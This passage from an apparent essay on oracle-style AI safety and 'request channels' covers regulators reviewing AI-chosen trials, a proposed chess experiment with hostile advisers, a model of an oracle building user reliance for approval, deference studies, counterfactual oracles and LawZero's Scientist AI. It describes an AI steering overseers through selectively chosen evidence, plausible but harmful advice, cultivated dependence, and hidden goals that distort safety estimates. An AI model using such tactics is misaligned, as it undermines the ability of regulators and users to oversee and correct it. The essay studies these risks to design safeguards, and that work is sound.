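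Choosing at random isn't always best. In another of their examples, two facts each have a score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the request is justified if the scores add up to at least 1. A listener who accepts any single score above 1/2 will be wrong a quarter of the time, and so will one who checks a claim at random. But if the listener demands to see one score of at least 2/3, the error rate falls to a sixth, because the higher threshold makes up for the speaker's freedom to pick the better score. A regulator who lets a system choose which result to present should therefore ask for a stronger result than usual.

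Letting the party being tested choose how it is tested can also be useful. *Information transmission in persuasion models* (2024) describes an employer who offers job candidates several ways to be evaluated, including one aimed at people with strong technical skills. Under certain conditions, the employer does better this way than by ignoring what candidates say. But the employer still designs the tests, and a regulator that let an AI system write its own tests would give up that control.

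The regulator in these examples also has an incentive to stick to the rule. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, in the case of two facts, the listener has no reason to abandon the best rule after hearing the speaker's claim. This makes the rule easier to keep than a promise to demand 90% confidence.

The theory assumes that a check reveals the truth. A second analysis can expose a large discrepancy, as when Robin's researchers found a much smaller effect than the system had. But suppose the regulator's check exposed a bad hospital only 13.6% of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught the dangerous command. Even the best rule would then give the wrong verdict about 46% of the time, hardly better than the 50% error rate from approving every drug. A regulator with limited time should probably make one thorough check rather than several superficial ones.

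### More proposals than laboratories can test

Scientists already face this problem with AI systems that nobody suspects of steering. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a Google DeepMind essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that AI has made ideas easy to produce while tests remain slow and expensive. Cells take time to grow, and many scientists struggle to get enough time in the facilities they need. The essay calls this the validation bottleneck and says it is getting worse in most fields.

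Automated laboratories could help somewhat, but they suit only some fields and are expensive to build. Computers can check a mathematical proof if someone writes it in a formal language. Even so, the DeepMind researcher Thang Luong expects AI to produce breakthroughs in mathematics faster than people can review them, which he calls "proof indigestion". Long reports in other fields also take work to review. Another researcher, Vivek Natarajan, warned that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole report, and it may take a scientist with deep expertise to find it.

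When a laboratory can't test every proposal, a system that ranks its own proposals may largely decide which ones are tested. In their first round, Robin's researchers chose five drugs from 30, which can be done in 142,506 ways. If a laboratory simply follows the system's ranking, the system makes that choice, which amounts to about 17 bits. If the system put a promising drug in twentieth place, nobody would test it or learn that the ranking was wrong.

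Following the expert instead can give worse results. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two based on his reading and decades of experience, and DeepMind's Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and helped the cells regenerate.

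This is one case, and the company that built Co-Scientist chose to publicise it. If the two successful drugs had been randomly distributed among the five, there would have been a 30% chance that both were on Co-Scientist's list. But the case shows the drawback of a cautious policy, since a laboratory that tested only what its own expert found plausible would have missed both drugs.

In Peltz's case, the laboratory could test both lists, so it didn't have to choose between them. When people must choose, the bookshop experiment suggests that arguments sway them far more than the order of a list. Scientists may rely more on the order than shoppers do, since a ranking from a system with a good record is informative. They may also choose whichever proposal comes with the best explanation, which would favour a system that writes well.

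A laboratory could keep one of its five places for a drug drawn at random from those it would otherwise leave untested. With 26 such drugs, one that the system had ranked too low would have only about a 4% chance of being picked in each round. Over many rounds, though, the laboratory would learn whether the system's low-ranked proposals do worse than its high-ranked ones. In exchange, it would have four places instead of five for proposals chosen on merit.

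### Judging advice one could not have produced

A defender of the request channel can reply that reviewers don't need to be as clever as the system, because people often recognise a good answer they couldn't have found. Anyone can check that a key opens a lock, and a mathematician may follow a proof that took someone else years to discover.

This reply works well when a check is quick and decisive. It is less clear that it works for drug trials, where checking may mean another year of work. One of Co-Scientist's most striking successes was also unusually easy to review. The microbiologist José Penadés asked it how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Its first suggestion matched the unpublished answer his team had taken most of a decade to work out, so he could judge it immediately. A scientist who hadn't done that work would have had five ranked explanations and no quick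 way to tell which was right.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes using chess to study this question. A player receives advice from a program far stronger than either player in the game. The program is randomly assigned at the start to be either friendly, in which case it aims to help the player win, or hostile, in which case it aims to make the player lose. The player knows the odds but not which kind of adviser they have. A hostile adviser is likely enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it.

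The experimenters would find out whether players do better by listening to the adviser than by ignoring it. They could also look for the lowest chance of the adviser being friendly at which its advice is worth hearing. A threshold of 40% would be worse news about powerful oracles than one of 20%. The experimenters could vary the length of the messages, allow questions, or widen the gap in skill. To see whether advice changed anything, they could make the player choose a move first, then allow a switch only to a move the adviser had proposed.

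The hostile adviser has to suggest moves that look good to a person and turn out badly several moves later, because the player would stop listening if it recommended obviously terrible ones. It might give sound advice for a while to win trust, but that could leave the player in such a strong position that they win without further help. The best move in chess can look bizarre to a human player, so the friendly adviser may have to recommend a weaker move that the player can understand. It also can't prove its good intentions by anything it says, since the hostile adviser can say the same.

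Training the advisers would take millions of games, so Miller and colleagues planned to use a machine as the player at first and bring in people afterwards. In one variant, the player would hear from friendly and hostile advisers together without knowing which was which. The advisers could also debate each other's suggestions.

The quiz in which people earned money for right answers offers a rough comparison. If Claude had been equally likely to argue for the right answer and the wrong one, people would have been right about 72% of the time. The value of an untrustworthy adviser depends on how well people would do without one. A score of 72% is far better than guessing between two answers, but people who could have scored 80% alone would have done better to ignore Claude.

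Chess players in a hopeless position have almost nothing to lose, so they would probably follow even an adviser they believed to be hostile. Miller and colleagues regard such positions as uninformative and would design the experiment to avoid them. Regulators may not be able to avoid similar situations, such as an epidemic with no treatment, where people might approve a doubtful drug because refusing it also looks disastrous. Careful review would then be least likely when the stakes were highest.

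Chess is also easier to review than most science, because a game ends within hours and has a clear result. A regulator may never find out that a different set of trials would have led to a better decision.

A closer test of a request channel would forbid the adviser to recommend moves. The adviser could only ask a neutral chess program to evaluate particular lines of play, and would have to report the evaluations truthfully. A hostile adviser would ask about the lines that made a bad move look good, and the player would have to work out which other lines to ask about.

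## Does a long working relationship give the system more influence?

A regulator's reviewers might read hundreds of reports from the same system over ten years. If most turned out to be right, the reviewers would probably check the next one less carefully than they checked the first. Oberman's mathematical model of this process uses his scale from boxed oracle to agent. The influence coefficient, ε (epsilon), gives a person's place on the scale. If ε is 0.2, the person does what the oracle suggests 20% of the time, and otherwise does what they would have done without it.

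### How reliance builds up

Each message changes the coefficient according to the rule

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here δ (delta) is the rate at which reliance fades when nothing keeps it up, and η (eta) is how strongly the message builds reliance. η is zero for a plain answer and higher for a message that flatters the person or encourages them to come back for more. The last term, 1 − ε, is the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so each message makes a fraction η of that remaining behaviour follow it.

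Suppose η is 0.1 and reliance never fades. Starting from zero, ε rises to 10% after one message, 19% after two, 27% after three and 88% after 20. If reliance fades at a rate of δ = 0.05, ε levels off at η/(η + δ), or two-thirds.

Suppose an inspector checks the oracle before anyone uses it and finds that the person ignores its advice, so ε is zero. The inspector then adds a rule that no message may shift the probability of what happens next by more than ε. Every message obeys this rule automatically, because if a person follows advice 20% of the time, one message can't shift the probability by more than 20 percentage points. The limit rises with ε, so the oracle's influence can grow from zero to 88% without any message breaking the rule.

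Examining each message's recommendation more closely wouldn't solve this, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person was about to do anyway. Such a message doesn't change what the person does at the time, so a check on its immediate effects would find nothing.

### When building reliance pays

The oracle's only objective in the model is total approval across all its messages; drugs and power are not part of that objective. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer it has or send a slightly less helpful message that builds reliance but lowers approval by an amount c. The second option can still increase total approval, because people who rely on the oracle second-guess it less and rate the same answer more highly, which raises approval by α (alpha) times ε.

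Whether this benefits the oracle depends on how much weight it gives to later rounds. Its discount factor, γ (gamma), is the weight it gives to approval one round from now, relative to the same approval now. A factor of zero means that only the current message counts, and a factor close to one means that approval in the next round counts almost as much as approval now.

Without fading, the first reliance-building message costs c and adds αη to approval in every later round. Those later rounds are together worth γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, which adds up to γ/(1 − γ). The message therefore pays for itself if αηγ/(1 − γ) is greater than c, or equivalently if

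γ > c / (c + αη).

If reliance fades, the c in the denominator becomes c(1 − δ), which raises the threshold.

In Oberman's example, α is 1, c is 0.1 and η is 0.01, so the threshold discount factor is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An oracle with a discount factor of 0.9 values all later rounds together at 9 times the current one. By sending a message that builds reliance, it would lose 0.1 in the current round and gain 0.09 from later ones, so it gives only helpful answers. At 0.95, later rounds are worth 19 times the current one, so the gain rises to 0.19 and the oracle builds reliance.

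The oracle eventually stops sending reliance-building messages, because each one wins over less behaviour than the one before. At 0.95 it sends 64 in a row, which takes ε to about 47%, and at 0.99 it sends 229, which takes ε to 90%. From then on it gives only its most helpful answers, so an auditor who arrived after that point would see only those.

The oracle has less reason to build reliance in a short session because it has fewer rounds in which to benefit. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and ε returns to zero after every session. In a 15-round session, a reliance-building message sent in the first round can benefit the oracle in 14 later rounds, for a total gain of 0.097. That is just under the 0.1 the oracle loses by sending the message, and later messages would gain even less, so it never sends one. In a 16-round session, a first-round message gains 0.102, so the oracle sends it.

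The difference between 15 and 16 rounds is small, because in a 16-round session the oracle sends only one reliance-building message and gains one percentage point of influence. By the same calculation, in a 50-round session it sends 27 such messages and has an influence of about 24%.

### Checks, caps and resets

Oberman compares three safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves open |
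|---|---|---|
| A check at the start | Reliance on the first day | Everything that happens afterwards |
| A fixed cap on ε | How much control the person can lose from then on | The incentive to build reliance up to the cap |
| A regular reset of ε | The incentive to build reliance, if sessions are short enough | How much influence the system could gain within a session |

A cap has to be set outside the conversation so that the system can't talk anyone into raising it. For instance, a regulator could have staff decide four out of five cases before they see the system's report. Oberman warns that the people who enforce a cap may use the system themselves, in which case the cap might not stay fixed for long.

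A person's total loss can also exceed the cap, because one bad step can make many later ones worse. In general, the most they can lose is ε/(1 − γ) of the total value at stake, where γ now measures how much the future matters to them. With a cap of 5% and a γ of 0.9, they could lose up to half. At a γ of 0.95, the limit is the full value, so the formula no longer guarantees any protection.

Whether resets work depends on numbers that a designer would have to estimate. If η were 0.1, messages would build reliance ten times as fast as in the example, and building reliance would benefit the oracle even in sessions of three rounds. If the designer had chosen 15-round sessions in the belief that η was 0.01, the oracle would spend the first 11 rounds building reliance and reach an influence of 69%.

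Neither a cap nor a reset undoes steering that has already happened. Oberman shows this with a world that starts in a good state but can fall into a bad one that nobody can leave. The person would stay in the good state if left alone, but the oracle always pushes towards the bad one. With a cap of 5%, the chance that the world is still in the good state is 60% after ten rounds and 8% after 50. Resets have the same weakness, because the risks from each session add up. A regulator may face the same problem after closing a promising research programme, since limiting the system's influence later won't bring back the scientists who have left. Installing these safeguards at the start is therefore much better than adding them when something looks wrong.

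Reliance is a risk even when the oracle's advice is harmless. In one version of the example, the oracle always recommends what the person would have chosen anyway, so they lose nothing by following it. But with ε at 90%, they could do little to resist if the oracle changed. This could matter whenever a developer updates a system, since reviewers who had learned to trust the old version would probably trust the new one too.

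### From advice to requests

The model describes an adviser, and a request channel does not carry advice, but much of the model still applies. For requests, ε could be the share that reviewers fulfil as written when they would otherwise have chosen a different trial or none. For reports, it could be the share of verdicts that follow the system's conclusion. Either share could grow with use. The system might build reliance by requesting a small trial with a quick, clear result that pleases everyone, instead of a slower trial that would teach the regulator more. It could also request the trial the regulator was about to order.

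Oberman proves that more reliance never leaves the oracle with less power, but the proof assumes that the oracle can recommend anything the person could do. This assumption is realistic for a system that writes freely. Without it, more reliance can reduce the oracle's power. In Oberman's example, an oracle's goal is served by a person doing A, but the oracle can only say "do B", so a more obedient person is worse for it. A system that has to pick from a menu of 32 trials could be in that position if the trial that would serve its goal isn't on the list. A narrow channel may therefore limit the power that comes from reliance, as well as the detail the system can specify.

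The model also assumes that a person either complies with a message or acts as if it had never arrived. Real people often do something in between. A driver who hears an unexpected direction might guess that there is traffic ahead and take a third road. Oberman shows that someone who can use messages this way can guarantee themselves at least as good an outcome as someone who can't, so the model may overstate how much control people lose.

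For a request channel, though, the model's most important omission is influence over people who judge the evidence for themselves. A regulator who studies a trial report and reaches their own conclusion isn't complying with anything, so by this measure the system might have almost no influence. Yet the prosecutor's method works on this kind of reader. A low ε therefore suggests that people aren't simply obeying the system, but the system could still be steering their decisions.

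The model also leaves out the quality of the advice, so reliance grows with η however accurate the oracle is. This makes sense for a worst case, but it omits the best reason to trust a system, which is a record of being right. Reviewers who have checked a system's reports for years and kept finding them correct have evidence that the reports are reliable. They would be wrong to ignore that evidence when deciding how much to check, unless they think the system might be waiting to mislead them in a case that matters more to it.

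### Does the system have to be patient?

Another assumption is that the system maximises approval over a long period. Developers could object that they don't build such systems. According to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), developers typically train AI systems to win approval in brief, separate interactions. A system that maximises approval only for the current message has a discount factor of zero, and in the model it never gives up approval now to gain influence later. Requiring a low-bandwidth oracle to maximise its reward on each question separately has the same effect.

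This objection works only if messages that build reliance get less approval when they are sent. If they get more, a system has reason to prefer them even if it ignores future approval, and short sessions won't remove that incentive.

There is some evidence that a long relationship gives the system more influence. Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and varied how much it behaved like a friend. In the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. Over the month, the friendlier versions also made people sadder when conversations ended and slightly more reliant (by 2.7 points on a measure that included acting on the chatbot's advice). Training on first impressions would therefore favour the versions that build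 more reliance, without the chatbot planning this.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of deference in real conversations, supports the same conclusion. It used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could leave users with false beliefs or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. In some of the severe cases, users asked for romantic messages word for word and reported sending them, and a few later said "it wasn't me". In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. But users rated whole conversations, so the ratings don't show whether they would have liked a less controlling answer just as much.

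### Does reliance grow with use?

Severe cases were rare in the study by Sharma and colleagues. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software. A drug regulator's questions would probably be more like the conversations about software than those about relationships.

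In more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe risks rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. This is only weak evidence that people come to defer more over time, because Sharma and colleagues didn't follow individual users and couldn't tell whether the cause was newer models, a change in who gave feedback, or users becoming more comfortable asking for advice.

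A trend across all users does not necessarily mean that each user changed. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) tracked about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Use of the chatbot changed considerably, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. Individuals mostly kept their habits, and their messages became only 6% to 10% more complex. The study measured what people used the chatbot for and how they wrote to it, so users might have become more obedient without it showing in the data.

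Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, came closer to measuring obedience. They collected the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people, covering up to three years. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Much of the rise came after the release of GPT-4o, and it may have happened because newer models made more suggestions. Across the whole period, users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of exchanges and did not follow one in 24.6%, so they followed about 43% of the suggestions they got. To show that ε had grown, we would need to know whether that 43% rose over time.

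Controlled trials avoid some of these problems because everyone starts using the same system on the same day. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Over that time, people became more willing to take its advice and felt closer to it. The increase in willingness was small, at about 0.08 of a standard deviation per session. It would matter within weeks if it continued at that rate, but five days is too short to tell whether it would continue.

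The result on memory matters more for Oberman's safeguards. Willingness to take advice rose in all three groups, whether their chatbot remembered earlier sessions, had a summary of a survey they had filled in, or remembered nothing. Kirk and colleagues also found that giving the chatbot access to past conversations had little effect on attachment, although people clearly noticed that it remembered them.

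This is a serious problem for resets. In the model, a reset wipes the oracle's memory and returns ε to its starting level. But ε describes the person's behaviour, and people remember earlier sessions even if the system doesn't. A memory wipe would still make it harder for the system to carry out a long plan. To reset the reliance itself, a regulator would probably have to replace the reviewers, for example by moving them to other work every few months. Even that might not bring ε back to zero, since new reviewers would hear from their colleagues that the system is usually right.

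Flattery seems to matter less for the growth of reliance than one might expect. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a 2026 trial with 1,364 people, three weeks with a flattering AI narrowed the gap between people's willingness to seek advice from AI and from friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than with a neutral AI, on a seven-point scale. This effect appeared early and lasted, which looks more like a single jump than the steady climb in the model. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports that people increasingly used a flattering AI as an oracle on personal questions over three weeks, but the trend did not differ significantly from those for a balanced AI and a challenging one.

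People who already use AI a lot may be more easily influenced through a request channel than by an ordinary chatbot. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), frequent users of generative AI were no more likely than others to ask for its advice on a new task, but they relied on it more once they received it. A system with a request channel starts the exchange, so reviewers receive its requests and reports without asking for them.

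### Reviewers who stop reviewing

Coding agents that ask for permission are the closest widely used equivalent of a request channel, and many of their users have stopped answering some of the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again before running commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience.

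In the model, reliance rises slightly with each message and fades if nothing maintains it. One click on a "don't ask again" button, however, raises reliance on a whole class of requests to 100%, where it stays until someone changes the setting. The designers of a request channel could prevent this fairly easily by not offering standing approvals or by making them expire. Reviewers could still approve everything without reading it, but they would have regular chances to stop.

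Expertise may not prevent reliance from growing. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time even though they recognised its imperfections. The paper also points out that such studies measure whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason well without it.

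Oberman's model also leaves out this loss of skill. It compares the person with someone who never had an oracle and whose abilities never change. But a regulator's staff who haven't designed a trial for ten years may no longer be able to design a good one. Resetting their reliance to zero would then leave them free to ignore the system but worse at the job than when they started. A cap that made them decide some cases alone would give them practice, but only if those cases included difficult ones.

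## Can a system be built that gains nothing by steering?

Caps, resets and random checks make steering harder, but a system that favours approving a drug will still favour it. Some researchers have instead tried to remove the reason to steer by designing a system that gains nothing from influencing people.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

The best-known design is the counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed alongside the low-bandwidth oracle. It earns rewards only when no person reads its answer. Suppose a health service asks how many patients will need a new drug next year. The steps are as follows:

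1. The oracle writes down a number.
2. A random device hides the answer with some small probability, such as 1%. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down immediately with a reward of zero. Only then do people read its answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits a year, looks up the true figure and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

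The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where F is the true figure, o is the oracle's answer, S is the score, and I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. An answer that talks its reader into releasing the oracle earns nothing, because there is no reward when there is a reader. The oracle doesn't know which case it is in, so it does best to answer every question as if nobody will read the answer.

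The score has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects the highest score by reporting its honest expectation. A common one is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. Suppose the oracle thinks that 10,000 and 20,000 patients are equally likely. If it answers 15,000, it will miss by 5,000 either way, for a squared error of 25 million. If it answers 10,000, it will be exactly right half the time and miss by 10,000 the other half, for an average of 50 million. In general,

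average squared error = variance of F + (average of F − o)².

In an erasure, nobody sees the answer, so it can't affect the number of patients. The oracle can therefore change only the second term, which is zero when it reports the average. Since only erasures earn rewards, its best answer is the average number of patients when nobody reads the answer.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as a network of causes and effects in which no path leads from the actual world to the oracle's reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains why people might want such forecasts. People who ask about future risks hope to prevent them, so a useful warning may turn out false because people heeded it. The paper also offers a variant that erases answers only in the system's internal planning model, so people don't have to discard real ones.

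Armstrong and O'Rourke's design needs an automatic scorer that the oracle can't manipulate. People also have to resist putting an erased question to a second oracle, because the first would then be forecasting a world shaped by the second one's answer. The reward doesn't restrict how the oracle reaches its answer, as SilentCal (2018) pointed out in the discussion of *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box*, so an oracle that found a way to take over outside computers could still use them to improve its forecast.

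### Forecasts that influence outcomes

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the first company made 25, the second 24, and so on down to zero. If the public saw it, each company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of its forecast profit. The network learned only from cases where nobody saw the forecast. Its error fell to zero in those cases, but not when the public saw the forecast.

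For example, the network learns to forecast 6 for a company that would make 6 if nobody saw the forecast. Once the forecast is public, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. By these formulas, every company's profit after publication is 30% above a perfectly trained network's forecast, and the squared error averages about 19 across the companies. The forecasts still rank the companies correctly, so they would mislead people about how much a company would make but not about which would make the most.

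If the network were rewarded for its public forecasts, it would do best to announce 10.5 for the same company, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. This forecast is self-fulfilling, meaning that it is correct once people have heard it. Rewarding public forecasts may not be an improvement, however, because some questions have several self-fulfilling answers.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle says 10%, they lose interest and 10% becomes correct. If it says 90%, they invest and 90% becomes correct. An answer of 80% would also become correct, but only precariously. Under the squared-error score, a self-fulfilling probability p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, and 0.16 for 80%. An oracle scored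 on what happens would avoid 80%, but it could choose between probable failure and probable success without increasing its expected penalty or saying anything false.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) distinguishes self-fulfilling forecasts from those with the highest expected score. The 80% forecast shows how the two can differ. The score favours answers close to 0% or 100%, so it rewards an oracle for making the world more predictable.

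The counterfactual oracle has no such choice, but Heitzig objects that it describes the wrong world, because the founder knew when she asked that she would read the answer. He proposes that the oracle report a range fixed by a rule, which also leaves it nothing to choose. Under a mild assumption about how people react, the range for a simple question runs from what would happen without any information to the value that repeated questioning would settle on. If investors reacted to ranges much as they do to single numbers, the company in the example would get a range of 6 to 10.5. A wide range may not help the founder much.

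*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) makes forecasters compete, so that one's gain is another's loss. This produces honest forecasts of what would happen under each possible decision, though the paper demonstrates this only in a toy environment.

### Can anyone score a request fairly?

The counterfactual oracle works only if an answer that nobody has read can still be checked. If the system requests a trial and nobody runs it, there is no result to check, and if people do run it, the system has already influenced them. No published design seems to extend erasures to requests, but there are several possible substitutes, not all of them published.

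*Forecasting instead of choosing.* People could list the possible trials themselves, ask a counterfactual oracle to forecast the results of each, and work out which trial they would learn most from. No one seems to have published this combination. After an erasure, people would still have to run one of the trials, chosen at random. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the oracle has no reason to forecast a treatment's effects well unless somebody tests it. At an erasure rate of 1%, the oracle would learn from about one trial in a hundred. People would also have to think of every trial, which wastes much of a very capable system's ability.

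*Rewarding expected information.* *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a published alternative, in which a separate model judges how informative each proposed experiment would be. This judge learns from simulations. The Scientist AI picks a theory, such as that the drug works, and imagines a result of the proposed trial. The simulation then counts for

log₂ [P(result | theory) / P(result)] bits.

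In the ordinary trial from the drug example, a positive result is 80% likely if the drug works and 38% likely overall, so this simulation scores log₂(0.80/0.38), or 1.07 bits. Misleading results get negative scores. The average score over all theories and results is 0.24 bits, the figure given earlier for this trial. Another model, the experiment generator, learns to propose high-scoring experiments more often.

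The generator gets its reward before anyone runs the experiment, so it can't gain by influencing people. But this doesn't ensure good decisions. The trial chosen to get approval scores 0.28 bits, so the generator would propose it more often than the ordinary one, despite having no interest in approval. The score also favours large experiments. A city learns more by giving free bus passes to 50,000 residents than to 5,000, but then ten times as many people have a reason to vote for free passes. Designers could subtract a charge for each person affected, though they would have to decide how large it should be. (These two objections are not in the published proposal.)

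*Drawing lots.* Reviewers could approve 32 trials and pick one at random, so that the system has no influence over which of them runs. This too is an unpublished suggestion, although the published generator already proposes experiments partly at random. A lottery doesn't settle who writes the list, and it would often pick a poor trial. As a compromise, the system could be allowed to raise any trial's chance from about 3% to at most 12.5%, four times its equal share. This cap would limit the chance of running a trial that served a hidden aim, but it would limit the best trial's chance equally.

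*Practising on old trials.* A system could also learn to choose experiments by practising on finished trials. It would pick which sealed result to open, and its score would depend on how much that result improved a forecast of an answer people already know. It would get no reward for live requests. This suggestion doesn't seem to have been published for request channels either. Its main weakness is that the archive contains only trials somebody thought worth running, so the system couldn't be rewarded for choosing a new kind of experiment. It also might not treat live requests the same way.

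Armstrong and O'Rourke propose judging a research project by comparing it with a randomly chosen one, which allows for new ideas. But their method rewards the system according to what people think after they have acted on its advice, so the system again has a reason to influence them.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The Scientist AI is the most developed attempt to build a system that has no goals of its own. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it. The central part of the Scientist AI is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a 5% chance of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

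The argument that this predictor would have no motive to steer starts from how developers train current language models. The models first learn to imitate human writing, and people write with goals in mind. The models then learn to give answers that people approve of, which rewards them for their effect on the reader. LawZero wants to change both stages.

The design labels almost all text with its source so that the predictor doesn't learn to imitate the text. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat is recorded in the training data as the fact that somebody wrote that claim. The predictor has to explain why they wrote it, and one possible explanation is that the Earth is flat. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI* that a large number of such pages would teach the predictor more about the people who write them, without necessarily convincing it that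 the Earth is flat.

LawZero calls the other change consequence invariance. Training uses a fixed collection of past data and doesn't reward predictions for what happens after people read them. If a forecast caused a bank run, the bank run could appear as an observation in a later version's training data, but no version would be rewarded for causing it. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't easily carry out a plan across several of them.

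In a 2026 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio contrasted this with an oracle trained to make its future predictions accurate. Such an oracle might lie now to get more computing power, which would help it predict better later. LawZero compares the problem to a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then loses on purpose.

Bengio and colleagues turn the argument into a mathematical bound:

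P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the share of predictors that would be dangerous, among those that fit the data equally well, if training favoured none of them. Where this share varies with the level of fit, R is the largest value. C is the largest factor by which training could accidentally increase the share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

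They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan had to get past 20 safety checks, and a predictor with random faults would wrongly approve the plan at each check 10% of the time. The plan would get past all 20 only once in 10²⁰ attempts. They argue that C is small because training never rewards the harm itself. But nobody has measured R or C, and the theorem's usefulness depends on how accurate these estimates are.

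The theorem also gives less protection against the kind of steering that matters to a drug regulator. A single estimate of 55% that should have been 45% could change the verdict of a regulator who approves drugs at 50% confidence, and an error that modest requires no coordination with others. The regulator's protection is the simpler claim that the predictor has no incentive to prefer approval, so its errors should not consistently favour approval. This is still considerably better than a system with an incentive to get the drug approved.

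### Could goals appear anyway?

A common objection is that training might produce unintended goals. A network that predicts well could contain something like a planner that behaves well in training and pursues its own goals later. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would have to distort many safety estimates in a consistent way, and that training penalises such distortions. The system must also state the reasons for its considered predictions in words, and the predictor checks each reason. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that training favours short explanations of the data, so ten extra bits of hidden instructions would make an explanation's prior probability 1,024 times lower.

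The reply is plausible, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could hold beliefs it can't express in words. There is also no full-scale system to test. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematical guarantees require training a model from scratch, and that adapting an existing model would be much cheaper but would lose those guarantees.

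### Who chooses the experiments?

A pure predictor would never ask for anything, which is a more specific difficulty for a request channel. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit the data equally well, the Scientist AI averages across them and has no goal of finding out which is right. Requests therefore have to come from some other part of the system that aims to get the answer.

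Bengio told 80,000 Hours that developers could build this part on top of the predictor, with information as its goal and a guardrail against harm, but he said this enters "the realm of agentic systems". A request channel based on the Scientist AI would therefore rely on a component that the safety theorem does not cover.

The best reply is that the component that chooses experiments can be simple. If the predictor's probabilities are honest, a short, readable program could calculate the expected information from each experiment on a list and pick the experiment with the most. It would have no hidden goals, though it would still have the weaknesses of any score based on information. The experiment generator in the 2025 proposal is a trained network, which is harder to inspect. It might learn to propose experiments that its judge overrates, even if it has no goal of influencing people.

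*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions the plan to have a second Scientist AI screen the experiments, since it is unclear why a trustworthy system would need screening. One answer is that an honest system may still propose a dangerous experiment, because the most informative experiment isn't always safe. But two copies of the same system may share blind spots.

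### Turning a predictor into an agent

Other people could give the predictor goals even if its developers did not. They could ask it which of several actions is most likely to make a company rich, carry out that action, report what happened and ask again. In the same way, a program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player if somebody always plays the move it rates highest. A regulator who always had doctors and nurses run the trial that a system ranked first would be doing much the same thing.

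*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges this and proposes using the guardrail to screen answers as well as experiments. LawZero illustrates the check with a recipe for a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the recipe's chance of working at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system gives no answer. This could stop an honest operator from making a dangerous mistake. But someone who controlled the system could remove the check, so the paper also calls for laws and treaties.

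LawZero now intends to build its own agent. Bengio plans to train the part that chooses actions together with the part that predicts harm, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit mistakes in the predictions. If this works, it might make agents much safer, but people would no longer carry out every action themselves.

### What a request-only system gives up

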